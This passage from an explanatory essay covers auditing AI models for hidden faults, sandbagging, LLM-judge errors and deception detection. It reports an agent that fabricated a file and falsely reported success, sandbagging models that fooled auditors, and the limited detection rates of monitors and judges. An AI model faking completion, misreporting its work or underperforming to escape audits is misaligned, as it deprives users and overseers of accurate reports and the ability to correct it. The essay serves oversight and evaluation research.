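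False leads can waste investigators' time and also make them less likely to succeed. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools was meant to make models more honest, but it often led them to report faults they didn't have. Investigators succeeded in 22.3% of runs with the tool and 35.5% without it.

### Planting faults to test the auditor

A search that finds no faults is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault if there were one. One way to measure this is to plant faults on purpose and see how many the search finds.

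Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, it averaged 22.2% across all tools.

At these detection rates, a clean audit may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose one model in ten has such a fault, and an auditor never raises false alarms but finds only 35.5% of faults. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls from 10% to about 6.7%. With a detection rate of 58%, it falls to 4.5%. To get that chance below 1%, the auditor would have to find about 91% of faults.

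Those detection rates may understate what current auditors can detect, since the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They may also be too generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. A real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a small team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The result comes from a single team whose opponents had designed the models to be difficult, so it doesn't give a general detection rate.

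In the same experiment, training on one correct example of a task brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could therefore train it this way before measuring it, without settling the harder question of whether it had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to train out of sandbagging than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

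Auditors' access also affects the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an earlier game in which several teams found a model's hidden objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. A planted-fault test should therefore give auditors the same access they will have in real audits.

Anyone who has measured a judge's error rates can use them to correct its results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates into the estimate, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's answers as the truth or apply rough corrections. Repeating the judgement can't replace measuring the errors, because *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that judges can give very consistent answers while being strongly biased by the order of the options. It also finds that a judge's ranking can shift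 by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so the faults planted to test a judge should come from the task it will do.

Testing an auditor with planted faults can't measure how well the auditor finds kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about errors planted in research, such as test data that has leaked into the training data. Bowkis and colleagues' argument most needs testing in research, and they propose having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan for testing safety researchers with faulty AI outputs, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

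### Limiting the stakes, or saying no

A verdict with a known weakness can still support a decision that people can undo. For example, they can withdraw an agent that sorts email and restore the messages from a backup, but they can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, an agent's research also supports the verdict on its successor, so an early mistake can spread to later generations. Keeping the previous generation available and having it repeat part of the assessment would make such a mistake easier to reverse.

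Developers can also avoid relying on a single check. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) considers Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behavior and the safeguards around it. It concludes that the risk of the model taking harmful actions on its own initiative was "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report. Readers can dispute each part of such a conclusion, which is harder to do with a single score.

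Human review is a common fallback, but people may lose the skill to do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that better automatic checking reduces the reward for being good at checking, so a safety plan that relies on human intervention should state how people will stay able to intervene. That means paying people to practise work that a machine usually does.

Declining to rely on an alignment check is the right choice when nobody can describe a concrete case it should reject and show that it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) goes further and argues that AI review can't replace human understanding of AI systems without a proof that the review is adequate. It proposes auditing whether the people responsible for the systems understand them. Those people might prepare for an audit by studying the code, which would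 be good, or they might use AI to produce answers they don't understand.

Refusing every unproved check would have serious drawbacks, including dangers of its own. Carlsmith argues that human researchers are slow and scarce, so if AI capabilities advance quickly and alignment research doesn't, there may be too little time to make the new systems safe. Declining to rely on a verdict works best when limited to particular uses. It works for longer periods only if developers also slow down.

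### Does this agent deceive its overseers?

Suppose a company wants to give an agent access to its customers' accounts, and the developer offers a benchmark result as evidence that the agent doesn't deceive its overseers.

1. *Narrow the claim.* Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, test whether an agent's reports to its user match the record of what it saw and did. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label by email, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a file under the label's name, sent that, and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so a benchmark that measured only completion would have preferred the deceptive one.
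2. *Split it.* Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, divide deception into fabrication, omission, and true statements that mislead. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only 18% test omission and only three touch on misleading truths. For the first two, the company can check reports against the record and require them to mention events such as deletions. It has no auditable specification for misleading truths. The parts also fall short of the original claim, because Zhang and colleagues test reports to users, while overseers also need honest answers about the agent's aims and abilities.
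3. *Look for counterexamples.* Zhang and colleagues put nine models under various kinds of pressure, such as conflicting orders and broken tools, in 477 tasks. Among runs with a clear verdict, the rate of deception ranged from none in 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 114 in 459 (24.8%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with none in 472, the true rate on similar tasks could be about 0.6%. The company should add tasks of its own, since its agent will handle customer accounts and not return labels.
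4. *Plant faults in the reports.* Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every run three times, including its own runs as one of the nine models. The company can take honest reports, remove a deletion from some and add a false claim to others, then count how many the judge catches. If it catches only half, the 0.6% becomes about 1.3%. Omissions need a separate count, because deciding whether a missing fact was important enough to report is harder than spotting a false one. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on a model's internal activity. Set to raise few false alarms, it caught 57% of the runs containing false claims, and with a stricter setting 19%. Its training labels came largely from the same judge, so it may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.
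5. *Limit what depends on the answer.* The agent could draft replies and look up accounts, while a person checks the record itself, and not the agent's summary, before any refund or deletion. Backups would let the company undo what that person misses.
6. *Decline the rest.* Nobody can yet audit a specification for "does not deceive its overseers" as a whole, so the company shouldn't accept the benchmark as evidence for it. In particular, it shouldn't let the agent decide whether its own replacement is safe, because that judgement would depend on the part of the claim that nobody has checked.
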